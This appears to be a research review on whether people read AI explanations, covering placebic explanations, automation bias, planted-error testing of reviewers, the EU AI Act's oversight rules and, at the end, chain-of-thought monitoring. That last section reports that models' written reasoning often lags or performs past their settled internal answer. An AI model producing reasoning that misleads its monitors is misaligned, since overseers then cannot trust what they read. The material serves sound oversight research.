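In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a simulated nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group saw no explanations. A second saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third saw real ones, which described how the app used her details to work out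 her needs.

On nearly every question about trust, the median answer was higher with either kind of explanation than with none, and the empty explanations did about as well as the real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four of the ten people in each explanation group chose it, while nobody without an explanation did. So the empty explanations may have influenced decisions as well as opinions.

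Eiband and colleagues offer this only as a tendency because each group had ten people. One of the "empty" explanations also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is poor, but the promise could have persuaded people who wanted the mother to lose weight.

In an experiment on detecting deceptive text, Guo and colleagues found that even highlighting words at random improved people's accuracy. Random highlighting can't show which words matter, so perhaps it led people to rely more on an AI that was better at the task than they were. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this possibility about explanation experiments in general.

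People sometimes follow an AI's verdict without being given reasons. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people to rate how sure they were that ten health statements were true or false, then reconsider after seeing an AI's verdict. The verdict came alone, with plausible reasons, or with poor ones, such as a remark about cats in support of a claim about humans. More than half of the participants moved towards the verdict even when it came without reasons. The type of advice made some difference, but often less than receiving a verdict at all.

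Several experiments found that bad explanations can do worse than none, so the mere presence of an explanation is not enough. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues' (2019) *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, participants underestimated the accuracy of an image-recognition system when its explanations made little sense to people.

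Even genuine explanations don't reliably raise trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of 213 people, found that participants trusted a system more with explanations than without, whether the explanations were visual, rule-based or in ordinary language. But in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise trust in any condition, and they lowered it for the most accurate system. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also reports lower trust with full explanations than with none, possibly because the full explanations were too long or complex. Participants trusted the system more with shorter explanations that compared its action with an alternative, although they did not consistently prefer the shorter ones.

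Some people's satisfaction ratings may also reflect how well they thought they had done. In Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment, useful and empty explanations earned equal satisfaction, and people given empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people given none. Satisfaction depended more on success, as people who made smaller errors in the later test tended to rate the session higher (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error).

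The most defensible version of this account is that reasons raise trust when they look sensible at a glance. People read enough to notice nonsense, at least when it is blatant. This fits the finding that pilots' average trust in the diversion planner was highest when it gave written reasons, even though the reasons barely changed what they checked. It fits less well with the low ratings intensive-care doctors gave the lists of five items, since several of them had read the lists closely enough to find them implausible. It also doesn't fit the maze experiments, where written directions did not make people accept more wrong exits than the suggestion alone did.

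### People's reports about their own reasoning

People might also wrongly believe that an explanation helped them decide. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. When asked why they made a judgement, people offer a plausible theory of what would lead someone to make it.

In one experiment, passers-by in a shop chose the best from a row of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one furthest to the right and only 12% the one furthest to the left. People explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone said no. The true cause is still somewhat uncertain, since people may have favoured the right-hand pair because they looked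 at it last, but it can't have been a difference in quality.

Someone who rates an AI explanation as useful may similarly be relying on the theory that reasons help people decide. If so, we should expect people to sincerely report using explanations that had no effect on them, and to fail to report influences that did. Among the cases here, the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire fit this pattern most closely. The developers who reviewed code differently from how they said they would also fit.

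People can also overestimate how much they understand. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, participants rated their understanding lower. Ratings fell less, or not at all, when people had to recall facts, film plots or procedures. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. One reason they gave is that people mistake being able to see or picture a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together.

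AI explanations can produce the same illusion of understanding. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people saw explanations of individual predictions, rated their own understanding of the system, and then took a test of that understanding. They lowered their ratings after the test. The illusion could both distort the ratings and help cause the gap between value and use. A person who glances at five familiar medical terms and feels they understand the recommendation has no obvious reason to read further.

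But many people describe their habits frankly. Software practitioners admitted to skimming permission requests and skipping an agent's reasoning, and students who never pressed the "Why" button gave sensible reasons. Misreporting also can't explain low ratings, or why people ignored explanations in the first place. It mainly makes interviews about what people read less trustworthy.

### Ratings that answer another question

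A high rating doesn't have to conflict with ignoring the explanation in a particular case, because the explanation may be valuable as a record. A hospital may want the reasons for each dose on file in case a family later disputes the treatment, even if the doctor doesn't need them at the bedside.

Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 people who design AI products at IBM about why users want explanations. Some reasons concerned the decision itself. Users wanted more evidence, especially when a recommendation surprised them, or more confidence in a decision they had already made. They also wanted to know what to do next. A manager using a tool that predicts late deliveries, for example, can do little about a delay caused by weather but might fix another problem with a quick phone call.

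Other reasons for valuing explanations had little to do with any single decision. Users wanted to learn where a system tends to fail, or to judge whether to adopt it at all. Doctors wanted to know how one system extracted information from their notes so they could write notes it would handle better. The designers felt an ethical duty to provide explanations. They also said users ask about a system's data and output mostly when starting to use it, and less in day-to-day work.

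If these reports are right, people should use explanations mostly in the first weeks, in surprising cases and after failures, but rate them highly throughout. Several findings fit this prediction. Intensive-care clinicians told Rahman and colleagues that explanations matter most for initial trust. More than half of the software practitioners wanted a lasting record of what an agent had done, and many skipped parts of its reasoning at the time. The shift planners may have valued the reassurance.

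The IBM interviews are second-hand evidence, because designers were speaking for their users. One designer said doctors cared most about having an AI tool that did not interrupt their work, and that adding explanations made this harder. A doctor could want explanations and still, on a busy day, choose to work without interruption.

Questionnaire answers can also reflect politeness. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) note in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* that people sometimes say they trust an AI system and then ignore its suggestions. The possible reasons they list include politeness, the wish to meet researchers' expectations, and overconfidence. An overconfident person who thinks the AI does well but that they can do better would not be contradicting themselves by praising the system and ignoring it.

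This account is hard to test with existing studies because most of them measured how useful or satisfying people found an explanation, but not what they found it useful for. It also can't explain Chan's bidding experiment, in which people misjudged the explanation's value even though it was worth money only for one prediction. A better study would first record what people say they want an explanation for, then whether they open it when that purpose arises.

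### The cases compared

The table gives the account that seems to fit each main case best. These are judgements made after the results were known, and several of the studies did not measure stated value.

| Case | What people rated or said | What researchers measured | Gap that appeared | Best-fitting account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors dosing on a computer (Nagendran and colleagues) | Usefulness of explanations, about 2 out of 5 | Doses with and without explanations | Little or none: low ratings, no visible effect | Reading returned too little |
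| Doctors in a simulated ward (Nagendran and colleagues) | Usefulness of explanations, 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4 | Gaze and rejected doses | High ratings, but no clear increase in reading when advice was unsafe | Reading returned too little, since doctors had already formed a view |
| Pilots and a false fire warning (Mosier and colleagues) | Evidence needed to diagnose a fire | Engine shutdowns | Pilots broke their own rule about checking | Misreporting for the false memories; none fully explains the shutdowns |
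| Pilots choosing a diversion (Sadler and colleagues) | Trust in the planner | Opening weather and charts | Highest average trust with written reasons, but almost no change in checking | Sign of competence |
| Predicting student drop-out (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*) | No ratings compared with reading | Hidden instruction and decision times | Explanations available but often not read in full | Reading returned too little when the AI agreed |
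| Shift planners (Rollwagen and colleagues) | Favourable comments, similar questionnaire scores | Gaze and accepted suggestions | Praise and some attention, but similar decisions | Ratings answer another question |
| Loan decisions (Chan) | Requests and bids instead of ratings | Explanations declined, changes in bids | People avoided or undervalued useful explanations | None of the four: willful ignorance and failures of contingent thinking |
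| Reviewing an agent's work (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Full trace ranked best for checking but worst overall | Errors caught | People valued the detail but disliked using it | Reading cost too much |
| Approving an agent's commands (Anthropic) | Nothing about explanations | Refusals of a dangerous command | Poor scrutiny of actions, not of explanations | Checking seemed to return too little after many safe prompts |
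| Chest X-rays with an evidence card (Han and colleagues) | No ratings reported | Gaze and decisions | None shown: people checked the image more | The card made checking easier |

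## How to measure whether an explanation was consulted

These cases may differ partly because researchers measured use in different ways. A click shows that someone opened an explanation, a gaze record shows that they looked at it, and a changed dose shows that something influenced them. Researchers need a measure that fits the stage of use they are studying, and they usually need more than one. The table lists eight measures, along with ways a reviewer, designer or tester could distort the results.

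| Instrument | What it shows | What it misses | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening log | Someone clicked to open the explanation | Whether they read it | Open it and close it at once |
| Dwell time | How long the explanation was in view | What the person was thinking about | Leave it open while doing something else |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rested, and in what order | Understanding and influence | Attract gaze with bright colours or extra text |
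| Think-aloud | Which reasons a person mentions while deciding | Anything they don't put into words | Mention the explanation to please the researcher |
| Comprehension questions | Whether the person took in the content | Whether it affected the decision | Skim for likely answers |
| Hidden instruction | Whether the person read one passage and obeyed it | Readers who refused to obey | Search for text that looks out of place |
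| Planted error | Whether the person caught a known error | How they caught it | Reject nearly everything |
| Swapped explanation | Whether the content affects decisions | Whether people it did not affect had read it | Choose a swap so absurd that everyone notices |

### Opening and looking

Logs of when users open an explanation are easy to collect for every decision in a system in daily use. But they work only if the explanation starts out hidden. The diversion planner displayed its written reasons beside the recommendation, so pilots had nothing to click. Putting an explanation behind a button creates a record, but the tutoring experiments suggest that it also discourages reading. And if an employer requires staff to open the explanation before they approve anything, the log will show that it was opened for every approval, whether or not anyone read it.

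Comparisons between groups can also be unfair. Han and colleagues counted either zooming in on the X-ray or opening the evidence card as a check, but only one group had the card. The researchers therefore treated this measure as secondary and relied mainly on gaze, which they could record the same way in both groups.

The simplest measure of dwell time is the interval between the explanation's appearance and the person's decision. That interval also includes time spent thinking about the case, so short times are more informative than long ones. Someone who decides in five seconds can't have read a 270-word explanation, but someone who takes a minute may have spent it looking at the patient's chart. The mean can also mislead, because a few very slow decisions pull it up. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, the mean time for a final choice was 13.2 seconds, but the median was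 5.9.

Eye tracking can separate time spent looking at the explanation from time spent looking elsewhere, but the results need careful interpretation. When the advice was wrong, Han and colleagues' evidence card increased gaze shifts by 41% per case but only about 20% per second, because people with the card also took longer. Extra shifts can also mean that the screen is hard to use.

Nagendran and colleagues also counted blinks, since people usually blink less when they concentrate. The doctors in the study blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's advice and explanations as when looking at the patient, chart and monitor. They may have read the AI screen less intently, though blinking is an indirect sign of attention.

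People can also look straight at something without noticing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. Eye tracking therefore can't prove that a person took in an explanation they looked at.

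Practical problems also limit eye tracking. Han and colleagues' participants sat in front of a fixed screen, and 96% of their cases produced usable gaze data. In the simulated ward, where doctors walked around, the glasses worked well enough for only half of the doctors. On a real ward, the glasses' cameras would also film patients and colleagues, which raises privacy concerns that a laboratory study with a mannequin avoids.

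### Speaking and answering questions

Having people think aloud can reveal uses of an explanation that other methods miss. Sivaraman and colleagues used it to find that one clinician had used an explanation to reject the AI's advice and another to accept it. But Nagendran and colleagues point out that speaking adds mental work and may change how people approach the task. Researchers also have to interpret the recordings before they can compare them. Silence is weak evidence that an explanation went unused, because experienced doctors may use a reason without putting it into words. Asking people afterwards is even riskier because they can misremember, like the pilots who recalled signs of fire that didn't exist.

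A comprehension question is most useful if people can answer it only from the explanation. Asking the sepsis doctor which of the five items came first mainly tests memory. A better question is whether the list would have changed if the AI had suggested twice the dose for the same patient. The AI Clinician's list would not have changed, because it describes the patient's group and not the dose. A doctor who answers yes has read the list but misunderstood it.

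Researchers also have to allow for guessing. Suppose a question has four options and 70% of people answer correctly. If everyone who doesn't know the answer picks an option at random, the share who knew it is

(70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60%

Some people can answer questions about an explanation from general knowledge, so a group that answers without seeing the explanation provides a better baseline. It is better to ask the questions after the last decision or after a few cases chosen at random, because people who expect a question after every case will read the explanation to answer it.

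### Hiding something to see who notices

A hidden instruction can show that someone read a particular passage, which few other instruments can do. But when someone does not follow the instruction, it is hard to tell why. In the student drop-out study, most participants missed an instruction that its designers later judged too well hidden. A fairer test would put the instruction in several places and include cases where the AI disagrees with the person. It would also ask for something harmless, such as clicking on a word, so that careful readers don't have to choose between following the instruction and giving the right answer.

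The hidden material should also matter to the task. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla placed in the prints they were matching, probably because they had learned to filter out irrelevant information. An expert who misses an odd sentence in an AI explanation may likewise be reading efficiently. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) compared how often doctors noticed relevant and irrelevant insertions in written radiology reports. One of four reports contained either a medical finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television show *Doctor Who*.

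Planted errors are closer to a reviewer's real job, and they can show researchers more than whether the reviewer passed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 71 attempts at tasks in which an AI agent's work contained a hidden defect. In one task, participants asked the agent to add up a customer's charges, and the agent handled refunds wrongly. Participants had to notice the mismatch, get the calculation corrected and check the new version. The researchers traced each attempt through such stages using people's messages to the agent and the code they ran themselves. Some people uncovered evidence of a defect but still failed to fix it, and a simple failure rate would have grouped them with people who never checked.

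The share of defects resolved rose from 27.8% in the study's first round to 51.4% in its second. A catch rate can therefore change a lot within one study, so researchers should report when they measured it.

A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 35% of players caught every threat, some of them by blocking every command. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

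A planted error can show whether the explanation helped only if the error is visible nowhere else. The game happened to include something similar. A few dangerous commands had familiar, harmless-looking names, and only the agent's history log, just above the prompt, showed that they would do harm. Players approved 52.5% of these, compared with 28.4% of other similar attacks. Many players apparently didn't read the log closely, though some may have read it without understanding the code. An experiment could deliberately plant a fault that shows up only in the explanation.

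Swapping explanations tests whether their content matters. The sepsis doctor, for example, might see five items from another patient's explanation. One group sees the real explanation, another sees a swapped one, and a third sees none. If decisions differ between the first two groups, the content made the difference. If they differ between the last two, people responded to seeing something that looked like a reason. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a similar design with good, poor or absent explanations, each paired with safe and unsafe advice.

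If swapping in another patient's explanation doesn't change the decision, people may have ignored both explanations, or read both and found both believable. For example, "low blood pressure" would fit most patients with sepsis. The swapped explanation should therefore look normal at a glance but contain something a reader would recognise as wrong for this patient. Researchers should use this test only in simulations or on closed cases, because showing a doctor another patient's data during treatment would be dangerous.

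### How far advice moves a dose

When advice is a number, researchers can measure how far it moved the person's own estimate. Nagendran and colleagues used a formula from earlier work by Yaniv and colleagues:

influence = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI suggests 200, and the doctor then prescribes 150. The influence score is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5, so the doctor moved halfway towards the advice. The score would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor had adopted it completely.

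The formula makes it easier to compare advice that is close to the doctor's plan with advice that is far from it. In the simulated ward, doctors changed their vasopressor doses much more after unsafe advice, but their final doses were also much further from the AI's (0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 after safe advice). If every shift was towards the AI's dose, doctors closed about a fifth of the gap in both cases. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages, and the shifts and final distances come from overlapping but different groups of doctors.

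The formula works poorly when the advice is close to the original plan. If the doctor plans 100, the AI suggests 105 and the doctor settles on 115, the influence is 3. If the AI suggests 100, the formula divides by zero. Nagendran and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using the distance between the final dose and the AI's dose. But that distance will also be small for a doctor who agreed with the AI from the start and wasn't influenced at all.

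Neither measure isolates the effect of the explanation. One doctor might move from 100 to 150 after studying the five reasons, and another might do so after seeing only the number. Both would score 0.5. A third might have moved to 180 based on the number alone, but stopped at 120 after reading the reasons and finding them weak. That doctor would score only 0.2, even though the explanation had a large effect. The formula measures only how far each doctor moved toward the advice. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers have to compare the scores of people who saw the same advice with and without the explanation, and analyze good and bad advice separately.

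### Comparing decisions with and without the explanation

For advice that people either accept or reject, the comparison needs four numbers. In this invented example, researchers randomly assign people to see advice with or without an explanation, and each percentage is based on 200 independent decisions.

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 90% | 85% |
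| Accepted wrong advice | 60% | 58% |
| Difference | 30 points | 27 points |

The bottom row shows how well people told good advice from bad. The explanation added 3 points (30 − 27). If the researchers had measured only the acceptance of correct advice, they would have reported a gain of five points and missed that people also accepted wrong advice slightly more often.

Three points could easily be due to chance. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment, is

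√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 200] ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −9 to +15 points. The explanation might have helped people considerably, or it might have made them worse at spotting bad advice. If the same participants rated it 4.6 out of 5, the interval would be exactly as wide. Narrowing it to three points either way would take about 3,000 decisions for each of the four percentages.

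The researchers should publish all four percentages and the final difference. An explanation that raises acceptance of correct and wrong advice by the same amount adds nothing to the difference, but it can still produce more correct answers if the AI is usually right. This is roughly what happened when members of the public judged skin photographs with written explanations.

### When one person makes many decisions

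The calculation assumes that the 800 decisions are independent. In real experiments, each person often makes many decisions, and one person's decisions tend to be similar because some people accept most advice and others reject most of it. Ten decisions by one person therefore provide less information than one decision each by ten people.

The usual correction multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by

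1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* describes how similar one person's decisions are, from 0 for no more similar than anyone else's to 1 for identical. Suppose each of the four percentages came from a separate group of 20 people who made ten decisions each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The variance grows by a factor of 1.9 and the interval by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.4. It now runs from about −13 to +19 points. If *ρ* were 1, the 200 decisions in each group would carry no more information than 20.

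The widening is often smaller when the same people judge both correct and wrong advice. Someone who accepts everything then raises both percentages, so much of the effect cancels out. But differences in how well people tell good advice from bad don't cancel out.

Differences between cases can distort results, just as differences between people can. In Han and colleagues' study, every participant got wrong advice on the same six X-rays. If those six images were unusual, recruiting more participants would not have helped. The researchers did adjust for a rough estimate of each case's difficulty. The analysis of the student drop-out study allowed for differences between participants and between cases, which is a good model for other studies.

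### What a planted test can establish

Anthropic avoided the problem of repeated decisions by showing each of its testers a single planted command. With 143 catches among 1,053 people, the rate is 13.6%, and the standard error is

√(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) ≈ 0.0106

The 95% interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%, which is narrow enough to conclude that most such testers would approve such a command in that setting. It doesn't show how people would respond to a different kind of command, or how careful any one tester was.

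With only 20 tests, the result is far less certain. If people catch three of them, the rate is 15%, but the simple formula gives an interval that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from about 5% to 36%. Even someone who catches all 20 could have a true catch rate as low as 84%. A manager who plants 20 errors a year for each reviewer can identify someone who misses nearly everything, but can't reliably rank the rest.

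### Lessons from airport baggage screening

Airports have planted tests in real work for at least twenty years. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and a message immediately shows whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. This second look is important because noticing one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. A reviewer who finds a planted error in an AI agent's work might similarly stop looking for real ones.

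Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. Reliability reached 0.7 after about 100 tests per screener, if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

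The researchers found that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, described how reliability grows with the number of tests. If a set of tests has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as long has reliability

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If 100 tests give 0.7, the formula gives only 0.32 for 20 tests. Reaching 0.8 takes about 170 tests, and 0.9 takes almost 390. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect a person's job or training, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

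Planted images appeared in 2.9% of bags at this airport, so a screener would need to inspect about 3,400 bags to complete 100 tests. A developer who approves 100 commands a day would need about seven working weeks to complete 100 tests if they were planted at the same rate. The exact numbers may not apply to AI reviewers, who might differ from each other more or less than screeners do.

The screeners' scores also predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An organisation that plants errors in AI output would need similar evidence that reviewers' scores on the planted errors predict how often they catch real ones.

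People miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among similar shapes and found that adding test trials with known targets helped them find more of the other targets. So a planted test changes the behaviour it measures. When students had to look for both T and O but all the added trials contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. Letters are much simpler than AI errors, but reviewers tested only with planted commands that delete files might get no better at noticing commands that leak data.

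Many laboratory results also look too good because the experiments include so many errors. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment were unsafe, as were about a third of the commands in the browser game. Han and colleagues limited wrong recommendations to a quarter because they feared that more would teach people to distrust the AI by default. Errors are probably rarer in most real work, and reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of them.

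If a test looks artificial, people can pass it without doing the real job. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that scores probably overstate how often screeners would detect real threats, but can still show which screeners are better. An obviously destructive command is a similarly easy test for someone reviewing an AI agent. Errors that AI systems have actually made would be a better test.

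The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the system monitored them, but not which bags contained a test. European Union (2023) rules forbid any sign that a test image is coming. Where airports use complete prerecorded images of bags, the library must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same one twice within 12 months. Staff who review AI output could also share examples with each other, so an organisation would have to keep replacing its tests. It should also expect people to read more carefully when they know that tests exist. This benefits safety, but the scores then don't describe reviewers who face no tests.

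**Consent and privacy.** An employer can tell staff that it plants tests, how often and why, without revealing where. The European rules require screeners to log in with a unique identifier, require systems to be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months, and let only authorised people manage the tests. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which makes it especially important not to judge anyone on only 20 tests. Logs of when people open explanations and records of where they look need similar limits, since they reveal how a person works from minute to minute.

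A planted test must also be harmless. A false dose in a real patient's record could hurt the patient if a busy doctor acted on it before a warning appeared, so hospitals would do better to plant errors in simulations or in copies of past cases.

### What to report

A system in daily use can provide most of the information an experiment would. Logs alone can't show whether an explanation improves decisions, because people choose when to open it and may do so mostly in difficult cases. But a hospital or company could hide the explanation in a random share of low-risk cases, much as Penda Health hid its tool's alerts from a comparison group. It could later review a sample of cases to find out which advice was right. The table lists the minimum results to publish.

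| Subject | In a study | In a system in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Display | What people saw, in what order, and whether the explanation started out open | The same, with the date of every change |
| Stated value | The exact question, when people answered it, and the ratings | The same, with the share of users who replied |
| Consultation | Share of explanations opened or looked at, median time, and missing data | Share opened, separately for accepted and rejected advice |
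| Verification | How often people checked evidence from outside the AI's account | The same, where logs allow it |
| Decisions | Acceptance of correct and wrong advice, with and without the explanation | The same for a reviewed sample, with the explanation hidden at random where this is safe |
| Planted tests | Number, type, share of all items, catches and false alarms | The same, with what reviewers knew about the tests |
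| Precision | Number of people, decisions per person, number of different cases, and intervals that allow for repeated decisions | The same, with no individual scores based on only a few tests |

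## Oversight rules and safety plans that assume someone reads the reasons

Many rules and safety plans for AI assume that human reviewers who can see a system's reasons will catch its mistakes. Airport managers can measure how often their screeners catch a planted weapon, but these rules and plans often don't require a similar measurement for the reviewers.

### From a reason to a correction

An explanation leads to a correction only if the system produces reasons, the reasons reflect what the model did, and someone reads them, notices a problem and can act on it. The experiments with doctors, pilots and other reviewers tested some of these conditions far better than others.

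| Link | What the cases show |
|---|---|
| The system produces reasons | Researchers usually supplied them. In everyday use, some AI providers show only a summary of a model's reasoning |
| The reasons reflect what the model did | Hardly tested. In the simulated ward, doctors saw the same explanations with safe and unsafe advice |
| Someone reads them | Tested with gaze, clicks and hidden instructions, with results that varied widely |
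| The reader notices a problem | Tested with wrong answers and planted commands. People reviewing a web agent's work caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display |
| The reader can act | Rarely tested. Some people who found evidence of a defect in an agent's work still failed to get it fixed |

Suppose each of the five links holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones do. The whole chain then holds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Making the reasons perfectly accurate would raise this only to about 41% (0.8⁴). If people instead read the reasons just 20% of the time, with the other links still at 80%, it would fall to about 8%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a better explanation may achieve little when few people read it. They leave out errors that people catch without an explanation, as the intensive-care doctors apparently did.

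### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing whether someone is creditworthy. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, which use it in their work, such as a hospital that buys a dosing tool.

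*Article 13* of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". So a system without an explanation feature can apparently comply if deployers can interpret its output another way.

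The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. It does not require proof that any overseer has opened the explanation, even if a provider offers a clear one along with a warning about automation bias and a working stop button.

The article's rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera footage, comes closest to requiring people to check a system's output. Deployers can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Even this rule doesn't require those people to read the system's reasons. It also doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

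*Article 26*, on the AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for oversight, but it doesn't show whether those people read the AI's explanations.

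Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the requirement to make overseers aware of automation bias is difficult to enforce. They also conclude that the Act's focus on providers does too little to address how design and context cause the bias. Awareness may still help, since training about automation bias led students in Skitka's study to follow somewhat fewer wrong instructions.

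The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. To answer accurately, a bank would need to know what its loan officer did with the AI's recommendation. The right might therefore encourage banks to record what their staff consulted, but it doesn't require them to.

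| Provision | Who must do what | Proof that overseers read the reasons | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Providers make outputs interpretable and supply instructions | Not required | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 14, human oversight | Providers make effective oversight possible | Not required | The same dates as Article 13 |
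| Article 86, right to an explanation | Deployers explain decisions to affected people who ask | Not required | 2 August 2026 |

The dates for Articles 13 and 14 come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers postponed the requirements for Annex III uses by 16 months and those for Annex I products by a year, partly because technical standards were late. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no new wording for Articles 13, 14 or 26. Lawmakers did soften a general duty to train staff about AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

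Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider sells the first unit of a credit-scoring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. For some regulated products, including medical devices, the Commission can also limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply where other EU law gives at least equivalent protection.

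The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments did not change the Act's general start date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. If a bank refuses someone a loan before then, it is unclear whether that person can enforce the right.

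### Reading a model's reasoning for signs of danger

Some AI developers' safety plans also rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI system reads a model's reasoning for signs that it intends harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, supports this approach because models need to write out intermediate steps to complete some difficult tasks, so a complicated harmful plan may have to appear in the text. The paper calls monitoring fragile, since changes in training could make the text less informative, and recommends using it only alongside other safeguards.

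Monitoring works best if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested one part of this: whether the text keeps pace with the answer forming inside the model. They gave nine open models seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they used the model's internal activity to estimate the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 30%. They then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet, and counted the text and the model as aligned if both or neither had reached it.

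On average, 61.9% of steps were aligned. In 58% of the mismatches, the model's internal answer had already settled while the text continued as if the model were still working on it. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers. Alignment depended heavily on the task, at 91% for one model on logic problems with an explicit structure and 4% for another on planning problems.

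These figures measure timing, not honesty, so a student who sees the answer at once and then writes out the working would also score badly. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, a long passage of apparent double-checking could make a reviewer more confident in an answer that the passage did nothing to test. Monitoring for harmful plans is easier, because the plan only has to appear somewhere in the text, even if the rest poorly explains how the model reached its answer.

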